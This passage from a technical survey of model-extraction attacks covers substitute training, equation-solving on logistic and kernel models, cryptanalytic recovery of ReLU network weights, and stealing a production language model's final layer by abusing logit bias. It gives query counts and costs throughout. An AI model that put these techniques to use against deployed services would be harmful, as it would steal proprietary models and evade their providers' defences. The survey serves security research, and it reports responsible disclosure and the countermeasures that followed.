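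Random targets and iteration worked best together. On signs, a random target with a single step lowered agreement by 13.5 points, although the paper's text reports that targeted steps raised it. With iteration, a random target raised agreement by 11 points.

The agreement figures for signs are lower than the 71.42% accuracy that Papernot and colleagues reported, but Papernot and colleagues used 1,000 seeds and Juuti and colleagues used only 430. The benchmark also contains up to 30 photographs of each physical sign. Juuti and colleagues kept any sign from appearing in both the copier's seeds and the test images. Papernot and colleagues did not, so their test was probably easier.

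Two other choices, the type of output the target returns and the substitute's design, affected agreement and transfer differently. When Juuti and colleagues trained substitutes on seeds alone, using confidence scores instead of bare labels raised agreement by at most three points, but with 50 seeds per class it raised transfer on signs from 25% to 35%. A substitute more complex than the target usually agreed with it at least as well as one of the same design, but 19 of 20 mismatched designs reduced the transfer of untargeted adversarial examples.

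### Small steps and large steps

For signs, raising the step size λ from 25.5/255 to 64/255 increased transfer by 8.5 points but lowered agreement by about three. Juuti and colleagues therefore recommend larger steps for making adversarial examples and smaller ones for matching predictions.

A small step leaves a stop sign recognizable, so the copier learns how the target classifies images close to real ones. A large step produces less natural images, but its size, 64/255, was also the most that an adversarial example could change any pixel in these tests. Large-step queries were therefore roughly as far from the original images as the later adversarial examples. This is a likely reason for the trade-off, though the experiments don't isolate it. On digits, large steps improved both measures.

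Papernot and colleagues found that a larger step size λ reduced transferability. Queries were needed near the substitute's boundary, but the published formula moves inputs away from it, so a larger λ could move them further away.

The colour shift gave the highest agreement on signs but the lowest transfer rate. Juuti and colleagues suggest that it helped agreement because the photographs differ greatly in contrast, and random colour changes imitate some of that variation. But a colour shift does not use the substitute's gradient, so it does not search for the boundary. In their final comparison, colour shifts gave similar agreement (62.5%) but a transfer rate of 27.5%, so the 9.5% in the table may be unusually low.

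Juuti and colleagues made their adversarial examples from the seeds, so the substitute only had to resemble the target near images the copier had already expanded. But they measured agreement on photographs of signs the copier had never seen. This difference could also explain how a substitute that agreed with the target on fewer than half of the signs still produced adversarial examples that worked 84.8% of the time.

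### Random noise around chosen images

If the copier only wants to alter certain images, it makes sense to query around them. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) did this in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, using random noise instead of gradients. They wanted adversarial examples for models whose defences hide or distort gradients, and they assumed that the target returned its *logits*, the raw class scores a network computes before converting them to probabilities.

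The copier makes several noisy versions of each image, from faint to strong, and sends them to the target. The substitute then learns to reproduce the logits by minimising the mean squared difference:

loss = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σⱼ ( Zⱼ(xᵢ + rᵢ) − Z′ⱼ(xᵢ + rᵢ) )²

Here Z and Z′ are the logits of the target and the substitute, rᵢ is the noise added to image xᵢ, N is the number of noisy images and K is the number of classes. A little noise rarely changes the label, but it changes the logits, from which an attacker can tell whether the correct class has become more or less likely. The method would lose most of this information if the target returned only labels.

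In one test on digits, Hashemi and colleagues trained two substitutes on 2,100 copies of the same 100 images, adding noise to the copies for only one of them. They then measured how much they had to alter an image to fool the target, as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The average was 1.57 using the substitute trained with noise, 3.10 using the other, and 1.25 with full access to the target's internals. The noise clearly helped, but the other substitute was trained on only 100 distinct images, so the test doesn't show whether noise is better than another kind of perturbation.

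They also compared their method with Jacobian augmentation on a digit classifier that blanks out a random half of the pixels. With the same limit on how much each pixel could change, their method fooled the classifier on 94 of 100 images and Jacobian augmentation on 47. But the two methods had very different resources. Jacobian augmentation had 150 seeds and received only labels. The noise method used logits for 70,000 noisy images, made from 10,000 originals, and then checked its candidate adversarial examples against the target as it refined them.

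### Starting from a trained network

*CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of queries by starting with a substitute that is already trained, a large image network built on a public dataset. The network's early layers can already detect edges, textures and shapes, so the copier keeps them and retrains only the later layers on the target's answers.

The queries are adversarial examples made on this substitute. A method called FeatureFool uses the substitute's internal representation of an image to find a small change that alters the prediction, which puts the new image near the substitute's decision boundary. The copier then sends the target the most informative examples, chosen by their margin, or distance from the boundary. Ordinary selection by margin tends to pick inputs that are very similar to one another, so Yu and colleagues generated adversarial examples in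 several ways to get more variety.

They tested the method on image services from Microsoft, Face++, IBM, Google and Clarifai, on tasks including recognising flowers, faces and traffic signs. They report high accuracy with about 3,000 queries for a model with about 200 million parameters. In their comparison, Papernot and colleagues' method used about 7,000 queries and had low accuracy, while Juuti and colleagues' method used about 111,000 and had high accuracy.

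The earlier methods trained their substitutes from scratch, so these figures don't show how much of the saving came from the queries. Juuti and colleagues point out that a target and substitute are already correlated when both derive from networks trained on the same kind of public data. Yu and colleagues say that some commercial services build customers' models this way. Copying a model trained entirely on unusual private data might take many more queries.

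### Reconstructing the training images

An ideal query set would resemble the target's own training data. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *INVERSENET*, tried to approximate that data through *model inversion*, which works backwards from a model's output to an input that could have produced it. Their method takes a large collection of public images instead of a small seed set, and it has four stages:

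1. Choose varied public images by repeatedly adding those that differ most from the ones already chosen. Label them with the target and train a first substitute.
2. Use that substitute to find public images far from the decision boundary, and send these to the target as well.
3. Train a second network, the inversion model, to turn the target's answers back into the images that produced them. Given the answer "class 2", it then produces an average-looking picture of class 2.
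4. Crop, rotate, blur and otherwise vary these pictures, send them to the target, and retrain the substitute on the answers.

Stage 2 looks for images far from the decision boundary, whereas Yu and colleagues wanted images near it. Images far from the boundary are more typical of their class and gave Gong and colleagues better reconstructions.

With 10,000 queries and label-only access, the substitutes agreed with their targets on 93.2% of digits, 86.1% of traffic signs and 75.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The public images were handwritten letters for the digit target and general photographs for the other two. For a commercial Alibaba Cloud service that sorts images into "porn", "sexy" and "normal", agreement was 76.87% after 1,000 queries and 80.53% after 5,000.

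The reconstructed images contributed little in Gong and colleagues' ablation, although the researchers credit them for the method's advantage over those that query only public images. Dropping the stage 4 queries lowered agreement by only about two points, and raising their number from 1,000 to 4,000 made almost no difference. The same increase in varied public images raised agreement on digits from 80.2% to 89.28%. The method's success seems to come more from careful selection of real images than from inversion.

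The ablation also fits poorly with the main results. With 9,000 queries in nearly the same proportions, agreement on signs was 75.59%, more than ten points lower than with 10,000. The extra thousand queries seem unlikely to account for the whole difference.

### How much depends on the seeds

JBDA's poor results on complex images suggested that perturbed queries stay too close to their seeds. If this closeness limits the quality of the copied model, a modest number of new real images should improve it as much as many perturbed ones.

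Juuti and colleagues' results on traffic signs support this. A substitute trained on 50 real images per class, about 2,150 images in total, with no synthetic queries reached 47% agreement. One trained on 10 per class, expanded to about 110,000 with large random-target steps, reached 47.6%. The seeds mattered less for digits, where 500 real images gave 93% agreement and 100 expanded seeds gave 97.9%. Handwritten digits vary less than photographs, so a few seeds presumably cover more of the inputs the target will receive.

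*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct comparison, because all three copiers saw only labels and used the same number of queries within each column below. The figures are fidelity percentages.

| Source of queries | Digits, 10,000 queries | House numbers, 24,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 9,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
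| 150 seeds with Jacobian augmentation | 81.5 | 26.6 | 31.1 |
| Real images from other collections | 92.9 | 87.8 | 54.8 |
| Real images of the same kind | 98.7 | 95.3 | 66.0 |

General photographs unrelated to house numbers produced a far better copy than 150 images of house numbers with perturbations. Variety seems to have mattered more here than resemblance to the target's data. Dziedzic and colleagues used fixed training settings for the Jacobian substitute. Better training would probably have narrowed the 61-point gap, but a gap that large is hard to explain by training alone.

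Queries do not always have to stay close to the seeds, because the kind of perturbation also matters. On traffic signs, colour shifts reached 62.5% agreement, while large gradient steps from the same seeds reached 47.6%. A copier who knows how real inputs vary can build that variation into the queries, but this takes knowledge of the task that the gradient rule does not require.

The random-target version is usually called JBDA-TR in recent tests of defences. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), which proposes a watermark, runs it for up to 50,000 queries, and *RADEP* (2025) uses both JBDA-TR and CloudLeak among its three test attacks. *DeepTracer* gives the copier seeds from the target's own training set, which is more generous to the copier than Papernot and colleagues' assumption. A survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), still lists Jacobian augmentation among attacks that are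 feasible when a service returns only labels.

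## Solving for the parameters of logistic models and neural networks

With enough confidence scores from the target, a copier can solve directly for its parameters. Each score is a function of the input and the parameters, so a query and its answer give an equation in which only the parameters are unknown. The queries can be random numbers, so the copier needs no seed set. A copier who expands a seed set instead uses the target's answers as labels to train a substitute, which is an approximation of the target.

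### Logistic regression

Binary logistic regression converts a weighted sum of d features, plus a constant, into a score:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here w is the list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the features, and β is the constant. The copier can undo the conversion with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives

logit(f(x)) = w·x + β

This is a linear equation with d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough if none of the resulting equations follows from the others. With two features, this means the three inputs must not lie on one line.

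Suppose the target has w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5, and the copier sends three queries:

| Query | Score | Logit of the score | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | β = 0.498 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | w1 + β = 2.498 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | w2 + β = −0.498 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w1 = 2.000 and w2 = −0.996. The small errors come only from rounding the scores to three decimals.

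Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic models this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the target on every test input, and their scores differed from the target's by less than a billionth. At Google's price this would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of features but not on the amount of training data, and an attacker can send them all in one batch. With only labels to work with, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 50 times as many queries for the same models.

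### More classes and a hidden layer

*Softmax regression* extends the model to c classes. Each class has its own weights and constant, which makes c(d + 1) parameters, and the score of class i is

f_i(x) = e^(w_i·x + β_i) / Σ_j e^(w_j·x + β_j)

Tramèr and colleagues solved these equations numerically by adjusting a substitute model's parameters until its scores matched the target's. With a small penalty on large parameters, the loss for this problem has a single minimum, so the search converges to it. On every data set they tried, c(d + 1) queries produced a perfect copy. Their largest example, a classifier of handwritten digits with 64 features and ten classes, took 650 queries.

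In principle, a copier could manage with far fewer. The logarithm of the ratio between two scores is linear in the parameters:

ln(f_i(x) / f_j(x)) = (w_i − w_j)·x + (β_i − β_j)

With precise scores, d + 1 queries therefore determine all the differences between the classes' parameters, and the output depends only on those differences. For the digits, that would be 65 queries instead of 650.

Tramèr and colleagues also copied a softmax model that recognised the faces of 40 people and had 412,160 parameters. Copying it took 41,216 queries, and the copy was close enough to the original to use for model inversion. With it, they recovered recognisable pictures of all 40 people, using about a twentieth of the queries that inverting the target directly would have taken.

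The same numerical search works on neural networks, but less reliably. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on a network with 2,225 parameters. The network had 105 inputs, five classes and one *hidden layer* (a layer between the inputs and the outputs) with 20 neurons. The copy matched the target on 98.68% of test inputs after 2,225 queries, 99.89% after 4,450 and 99.96% after 11,125. A softmax model trained on the same data needed only one query per parameter for a perfect match.

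Neural networks are harder to solve for because their loss has more than one low point. The order of the hidden neurons doesn't affect the output, so swapping two of them in a perfect copy produces another perfect copy. The network halfway between these copies has two identical neurons and usually fits worse. A search that only accepts changes that reduce the loss can therefore stop at a *local minimum*, where no small change to the parameters improves the fit, although some distant set of parameters would fit perfectly.

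In a ReLU network, for example, one of the substitute's neurons may output zero on every query. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the loss, so the search leaves the neuron unused. Extra queries or a new random starting point may help, but neither guarantees an exact copy.

### Training examples inside a kernel model

Solving for a model's parameters can also expose the data it was trained on. A *kernel* is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The common radial-basis-function (RBF) kernel, K(x, x′) = e^(−γ‖x − x′‖²), equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. *Kernel logistic regression* replaces the weighted sum for class i in a softmax model with

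Σ_r α_{i,r} K(x, x_r) + β_i

where the x_r are examples from the training set, known as representers. The model cannot make a prediction without them, so they are among the unknowns in the copier's equations.

Tramèr and colleagues built a kernel logistic regression model with 20 images of handwritten digits as representers. It had 1,490 unknowns, of which 1,280 were the pixels of those images. They made 5,000 queries, each returning ten scores, and solved the resulting 50,000 equations starting from random images. Several of the recovered images closely resembled individual training images.

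In this test, the copier knew how many representers there were. Guessing too high would do no harm, since the extra representers can have weights of zero. To test a guess that was far too low, Tramèr and colleagues built a second model that stored all 1,257 training images and solved for only ten representers. The recovered images looked like the average training image of a class, so the model still leaked information about its training data, but the information was less specific. None of the prediction services they reviewed offered this type of model.

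### Amazon's logistic models

Amazon's service offered logistic regression, and Tramèr and colleagues tested equation solving on models they had trained in their own account. The equations apply to the transformed features, so they first had to work out how Amazon transformed the inputs, which was harder than solving the equations.

By default, Amazon applied *quantile binning* to numeric features. It divided the training values of a feature such as income into ranges that each held the same number of records, then replaced the income with yes-or-no features, one for each range. The copier knows the possible incomes but not where the ranges begin and end.

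Line search can find these boundaries. Raising the income within a range leaves the score unchanged, but crossing into the next range changes the score because a different weight applies. Tramèr and colleagues located each boundary to within 0.001. The boundaries also show how incomes were distributed in the training data.

Every income switched on exactly one of the yes-or-no features, so the copier could not set them freely to get convenient equations. But Amazon accepted incomplete inputs and set all the features for a missing value to zero. A query containing only an income therefore gave an equation with just one weight and the constant.

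| Target | Binning | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data with two features | Yes | 278 | $0.03 |
| Handwritten digits | No | 650 | $0.07 |
| Iris flower measurements | Yes | 644 | $0.07 |
| Census records | Yes | 1,485 | $0.15 |

All four copies matched their targets on every tested input. The query counts include the queries used to search for boundaries, whose answers also served as equations. Amazon's documentation didn't fully describe the transformations, so Tramèr and colleagues guessed the missing details, copied the model, and checked whether the copy agreed with the target.

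### Kinks in a ReLU network

An alternative to numerical search can recover the weights of a ReLU network almost exactly. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the problem as one of codebreaking. Many ciphers alternate fixed non-linear steps with linear steps that contain a secret key. A ReLU network has the same structure, with weights in place of the key, but it is not designed to withstand chosen queries.

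As long as no ReLU neuron switches between outputting zero and passing on its weighted sum, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. At a *critical point*, where some neuron's sum is zero, the gradient jumps. An attacker can work out that neuron's weights from the size of the jump in each direction.

Suppose that in some region the target computes

f(x) = 10 + 5x1 + 4x2 + 3·ReLU(2x1 − x2 − 1)

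where the first three terms combine the effects of all the other neurons. The copier, who doesn't know any of these numbers, moves along the line x2 = 0. Near x1 = 0 the output follows 10 + 5x1, and near x1 = 1 it follows 7 + 11x1. The slopes differ, so there must be a kink in between. The two lines meet at x1 = 0.5, where both give 12.5. If the target also returns 12.5 there, this is almost certainly the only kink on the segment. Otherwise the copier splits the segment and searches each part.

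The copier then measures the gradient on both sides of the kink by nudging one feature at a time. It is (5, 4) on the left and (11, 1) on the right. Everything else cancels out in the difference, (6, −3), which is the neuron's weights, (2, −1), multiplied by its outgoing weight of 3. The neuron's sum is zero at (0.5, 0), so its constant on the same scale must be −3. The common factor of 3 does not matter, because the copier can make up for it in the next layer.

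The sign does matter, because subtracting the gradients in the other order would have given weights of (−6, 3) and made the copied neuron active on the wrong side of the kink. If the layer is no wider than the input, the copier can usually determine the sign by finding two inputs, one that raises this neuron's sum and one that lowers it, without changing the other neurons' sums. The correct sign is the one for which the input that changes the output is the one that raises the sum.

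With the first layer known, the copier can calculate its output for any input, treat that output as the input to a network with one layer fewer, and repeat the procedure. Carlini and colleagues had to solve several problems to make this work in deeper networks:

- A kink may belong to any layer. The copier runs the first-layer calculation on many kinks and keeps the weights that come up repeatedly. Kinks from deeper layers give results that look random.
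- On average, half the neurons in a layer output zero at any given input, which hides the weights attached to them. The copier has to combine partial results from several kinks of the same neuron.
- Errors grow from layer to layer. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, enough to prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues added a step that refines the weights already found before going deeper.

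They did not find an efficient way to recover the signs in general. For most deeper layers, they tried every combination of signs. The number of combinations doubles with each neuron, so a layer with thirty neurons has about a billion.

The table shows some of the networks they copied. The error is an upper bound on how far the copy's output can be from the target's.

| Neurons per layer, from input to output | Parameters | Queries | Largest error |
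|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 32, 1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80, 40, 20, 1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40, 20, 10, 10, 1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

These copies are functionally equivalent for most practical purposes, but they took between about 24 and 200 queries per parameter. Jagielski and colleagues had earlier attacked the first two networks with roughly half as many queries, but their copies' outputs could be off by more than 20. The savings Carlini and colleagues report are for networks with two hidden layers, where the previous method needed 64 times as many queries or failed altogether.

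The method also makes generous assumptions about the copier, who must know the number and size of the layers, be able to send any numbers as input, and receive the raw output, calculated with 64-bit precision (about 16 significant digits). Carlini and colleagues consider only the ReLU assumption fundamental, because a smooth network has no kinks to find. They expected noise or label-only answers to easily defeat this version of the attack.

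### Signs and deeper layers

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) recovers signs in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each neuron. Starting at a kink, the copier makes a small change to the input that affects one neuron much more than the others, then makes the opposite change. The change that activates the neuron tends to move the output more. Other neurons can mask this effect at any single kink, so the copier repeats the test at 200 kinks and uses the overall result.

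They tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters. Trying every combination of signs would have taken up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts per layer. The new method, combined with two faster ones for the first and last layers, took about half an hour on a 256-core computer. However, the experiment started from weights already known up to their signs, so it did not show that anyone could copy the whole network.

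*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), by Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, sped up sign recovery and found that finding the weights was the harder part, taking most of the remaining time. *Navigating the Deep* (2025), by Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, reported that both this attack and the original one failed in practice beyond the third layer.

Liu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. In deep layers, the equations the copier collects may not be independent enough to determine all of a neuron's weights, in which case the original method returns wrong ones. The copier can also mistake a kink from a deeper layer for one in the layer under attack. After correcting for both, they recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, using only queries and answers. They describe their attack as the first complete one to run in polynomial time.

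These networks had only eight neurons per hidden layer, compared with 256 in the earlier sign experiment. The copy's relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space, but it could be higher on the rest even though the attack recovered nearly every weight.

### Exact copies from labels

A copier who sees only labels can't measure gradients, and so can't detect most kinks. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), by Chen, Dong and colleagues, proposed the first attack that in theory produces a functionally equivalent copy of a ReLU network from labels alone. It handled only two-class models and had to guess the signs, which takes exponential time.

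*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) removed both restrictions by using the shape of the decision boundary. The boundary between two classes is flat where no neuron switches state and normally bends where it passes through a kink. The copier finds a point on the boundary by line search and follows the boundary until it bends, which locates a critical point. The copier then uses the angle of the bend in place of the jump in the gradient.

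With this method, they recovered 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers, three of 256 neurons and one of 64. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that earlier attacks stalled after the third layer. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the last hidden layer being much narrower than the one before it, which avoids the problems they identified. The method might not have recovered a fourth layer of 256 neurons.

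Researchers also disagree about whether the attack always runs in polynomial time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by Ito, Miura and Todo, examines neurons that are active on almost every input. To find such a neuron's weights, the copier needs an input that switches it off, and they argue that finding one becomes exponentially harder with depth. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had treated these neurons as harmless, since a neuron that is always active is a linear function that the next layer can absorb. They had also found none in their trained networks. Ito and colleagues reply that with label-only access, even one such neuron can stop the attack, and ignoring it causes a considerable error. How often the problem arises depends on how common these neurons are in trained networks, and the two papers give different impressions of that.

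### Recent work on speed, precision and architecture

Several papers from 2026 try to relax the remaining assumptions. Much of the running time of the 2024 label-only attack went to grouping critical points by neuron. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) replaces that step and reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude. It also extends the attack to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) does not require the copier to know the layers in advance, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) removes the same requirement for convolutional networks.

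Precision may be a bigger obstacle, because many large models calculate with 16-bit numbers, which hold only three or four significant digits. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) use all of the target's outputs at a kink instead of one, which gives more information about the weights leading out of a neuron. They report better estimates at 64, 32 and 16 bits. These estimates do not yet provide a complete copy, though, and *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules out these attacks for its own targets, larger convolutional networks that run at 16 bits.

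Recovery also depends on the type of neuron. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary ReLU neurons with *leaky ReLU* neurons, which pass on a small fraction of a negative sum instead of outputting zero. On the largest network tested, the attack recovered between 51 and 57 neurons of the deepest hidden layer with leaky ReLU and none with ordinary ReLU. This is probably because a leaky neuron's weights still affect the network's output when its sum is negative. But the experiment gave the copier access to the target's gradients, internal values and parameters, so it shows where recovery fails, not what someone could achieve with queries alone.

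### The last layer of a language model

None of these attacks works on commercial language models. These models take text as input, so the copier cannot change a feature by a tiny amount, and they contain components other than ReLU layers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore started from the output end and recovered only the final layer.

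A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. It condenses the prompt into a list of h numbers, where h is called the hidden size. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to get a raw score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size. In the open LLaMA models, l is 32,000 and h is between 4,096 and 8,192.

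As a result, the logits are far from independent. Suppose a model has h = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and that one prompt produces the logits (1, 0, 1, 2) and another produces (0, 1, 1, −1). Every other prompt must then give a combination of these two lists, such as (2, 3, 5, 1), which is twice the first plus three times the second. A copier who collects answers to many random prompts will find only two independent lists and can conclude that h is 2.

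With a real model, rounding errors make every list look slightly independent of the rest, so the copier computes the *singular values* of the collected answers, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction. These values drop sharply after the hth, and the position of the drop gives the hidden size, h. For five of six open models, the method found the hidden size to within one. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the model turned out to use only 757 of its dimensions.

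The same calculation recovers W itself, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. An attacker cannot remove this ambiguity entirely using the model's answers alone, because a change in the earlier layers can cancel a corresponding change in W.

Commercial services did not return all the logits. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a *logit bias*, a number of their choice, to the logits of selected tokens. Carlini and colleagues gave four tokens a large bias B, which lifted them into the top five alongside the token R that was already the likeliest. If y_i and y_R are the logarithms returned for token i and for R, then their original logits, z_i and z_R, satisfy

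z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

The term that turns logits into probabilities is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. Each query reveals four logits relative to R, and the copier repeats this with other tokens until the list is complete.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models. The table gives the cost of finding the hidden size and of recovering the full matrix. The figures marked "est." are their estimates.

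| Model | Hidden size | Queries for size | Cost of size | Cost of matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (est.) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (est.) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (est.) |

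OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), a separate study of the same weakness, estimated the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096 with less than $1,000 of queries.

The final layer is a small part of the model and cannot generate text on its own, but its width roughly indicates the model's total size, which companies often keep secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

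Carlini and colleagues informed the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. One measure they had suggested was to forbid customers from using a logit bias and requesting probabilities in the same query, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. The attack still works without the probabilities, because a copier can raise a token's bias until the token becomes the model's first choice, and the bias required reveals the logit. The best version of this search needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the service returned probabilities. Removing the logit bias would stop every version of the attack, but customers also use it for legitimate purposes such as restricting what a model can write. The researchers therefore proposed replacing it with a list of forbidden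 tokens, which would preserve some of those uses.

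## Finding linear and kernel boundaries from labels alone

If a service returns labels without confidence scores, a copier can no longer get an equation from a single query. The copier can still get equations from a linear model by finding points on its decision boundary, where w·x + β is exactly zero. Each label shows which side of the boundary an input is on, so a line search can find one of these points in ten or more queries.

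### Searching along one feature at a time

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed how to recover the weights of a linear model this way, starting from one positive and one negative input. For a spam filter, these could be an email the filter blocks and one it lets through.

Suppose the target predicts the positive class when 3x1 + 4x2 − 2 is above zero. The copier doesn't know these numbers but knows that (0, 0) is negative and (1, 1) is positive. Keeping x2 at 0, the copier tries (1, 0), which is also positive, so the label must change between x1 = 0 and x1 = 1. Halving that interval ten times leaves one less than a thousandth wide, around 2/3. Ten more halvings along the x2 axis place the other crossing near 1/2.

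Both searches start from (0, 0), where the target's total is −2, so the total has to rise by 2 to reach the boundary. Each feature's weight is inversely proportional to the distance its search covers to get there, so the weights are in the ratio of 1/(2/3) to 1/(1/2), or 3 to 4. If the copier takes the midpoints of the final intervals as the crossings, the ratio is 0.7509 instead of 0.75.

Labels do not determine the overall scale of the parameters. Doubling the weights and the constant leaves every label unchanged, although it changes the confidence scores of a logistic regression. A copy made from labels can therefore match the target's decisions without matching its scores.

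Lowd and Meek start from the positive input, because the origin is not always a good starting point, and change its features one at a time to match the negative input. When the label flips, the feature just changed must have a non-zero weight, and the direction of the change gives the weight's sign. The copier sets the size of this weight to 1, moves along the same feature until the input is almost on the boundary, and then steps back by 1. The target's total is now about 1 away from zero on this scale, so the distance to the boundary along any other feature is 1 divided by the size of that feature's weight.

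Changing a feature with a weight of zero never moves the input across the boundary. The copier tries one very large step in each direction and, if the label stays the same, treats the weight as zero. If the step is too short, the copier can mistake a small weight for zero. On a service that accepts only a limited range of values, the copier may have to start closer to the boundary to bring a crossing within range.

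### From copying to evasion

Lowd and Meek studied evasion, so they did not need a perfect copy of the filter. Their spammer wants to get an email past the filter with the smallest total penalty, where changing each feature carries its own penalty. If the filter is linear and the features are continuous, the spammer only has to change the feature with the most weight relative to its penalty, so approximate weights are enough.

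Real spam filters often use yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, so a line search has no intermediate values to test. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether such a feature can ever change the label is NP-hard. They nevertheless found an efficient way to change the label with at most twice the minimum number of feature changes, when all changes count equally.

The attack was tested on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. More than half of the runs that found a starting point came within 17% of the lowest cost. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer could use.

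*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to models in which one class occupies a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Its algorithms find evasions that change the input almost as little as possible, without reconstructing the boundary. Evasion can therefore take few queries even when an accurate copy of the model would take many.

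### Active learning as a copying attack

Lowd and Meek's method searches each feature separately, so what the copier learns about one weight barely helps it find the next. Methods from *active learning*, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, need fewer queries. Some active learners choose from existing inputs, while others construct their own.

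Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that any active learner that constructs its queries is also a copying attack. Suppose such a learner guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ after q queries, for any target in some family of models. The learner needs only a source of labels, which a prediction service provides, so a copier who runs it against the service gets the same guarantee with the same number of queries. This holds only if the target belongs to the family and the service returns the target's true labels, though some learners also tolerate label noise.

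A learner that chooses its queries can need far fewer labels than one given random inputs. With one feature and a threshold between 0 and 1, a learner needs about 1,000 random labelled inputs to locate the threshold to within about a thousandth, while a line search needs ten. For a linear model with d features, a learner needs roughly d/ε random examples to reach error ε, while the best active learners need roughly d·log(1/ε). With 25 features and an error of 0.0001, these formulas give 250,000 and 230. Both omit constants and smaller factors, so they show how the number of queries grows rather than exact counts.

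The figure for random examples holds for any distribution of inputs, provided some linear model fits all the labels. The figure for active learning needs stronger assumptions. In *Revisiting Perceptron*, Yan and Zhang prove such a rate for boundaries that pass through the origin when the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. Other proofs allow log-concave distributions, which include the bell curve.

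Without such conditions, the advantage can disappear. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that for some targets an active learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, as many as a learner with random examples. This can happen when one class is rare, as in Jagielski and colleagues' worst-case networks, because the copier has to find an input from that class by chance before starting a line search. Lowd and Meek avoid this problem by assuming the copier already has an input from each class.

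The meaning of ε also varies. A copier who constructs every query has no natural distribution of inputs on which to count mistakes, so papers on linear models often measure the distance between the true and estimated weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. A distance of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 0.6 degrees between the boundaries. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the two models disagree on about 0.3% of them. They could disagree more often on real inputs if many of them lie close to the boundary.

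### Halving the set of possible weights

Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, designed an active learner for linear models whose boundary passes through the origin. A *halfspace* is everything on one side of such a boundary. Their method tracks the weights consistent with all the answers so far and tries to rule out half of them with each query.

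With two features, only the direction of the weights matters, and a single angle describes it. Suppose the target's weights are (3, 4), which point at about 53°, and the copier knows only that both are positive, so the angle is between 0° and 90°. The best query is at right angles to the middle of this range, 45°, so it points at 135°. The target labels it positive, so the angle must be above 45°. The next query, at right angles to 67.5°, gets a negative label, which leaves 45° to 67.5°. Ten answers reduce the range to less than a tenth of a degree.

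With more features, the remaining possibilities form a many-sided region, and finding a query that cuts it exactly in half is usually too slow. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues approximate the region with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and repeat three steps:

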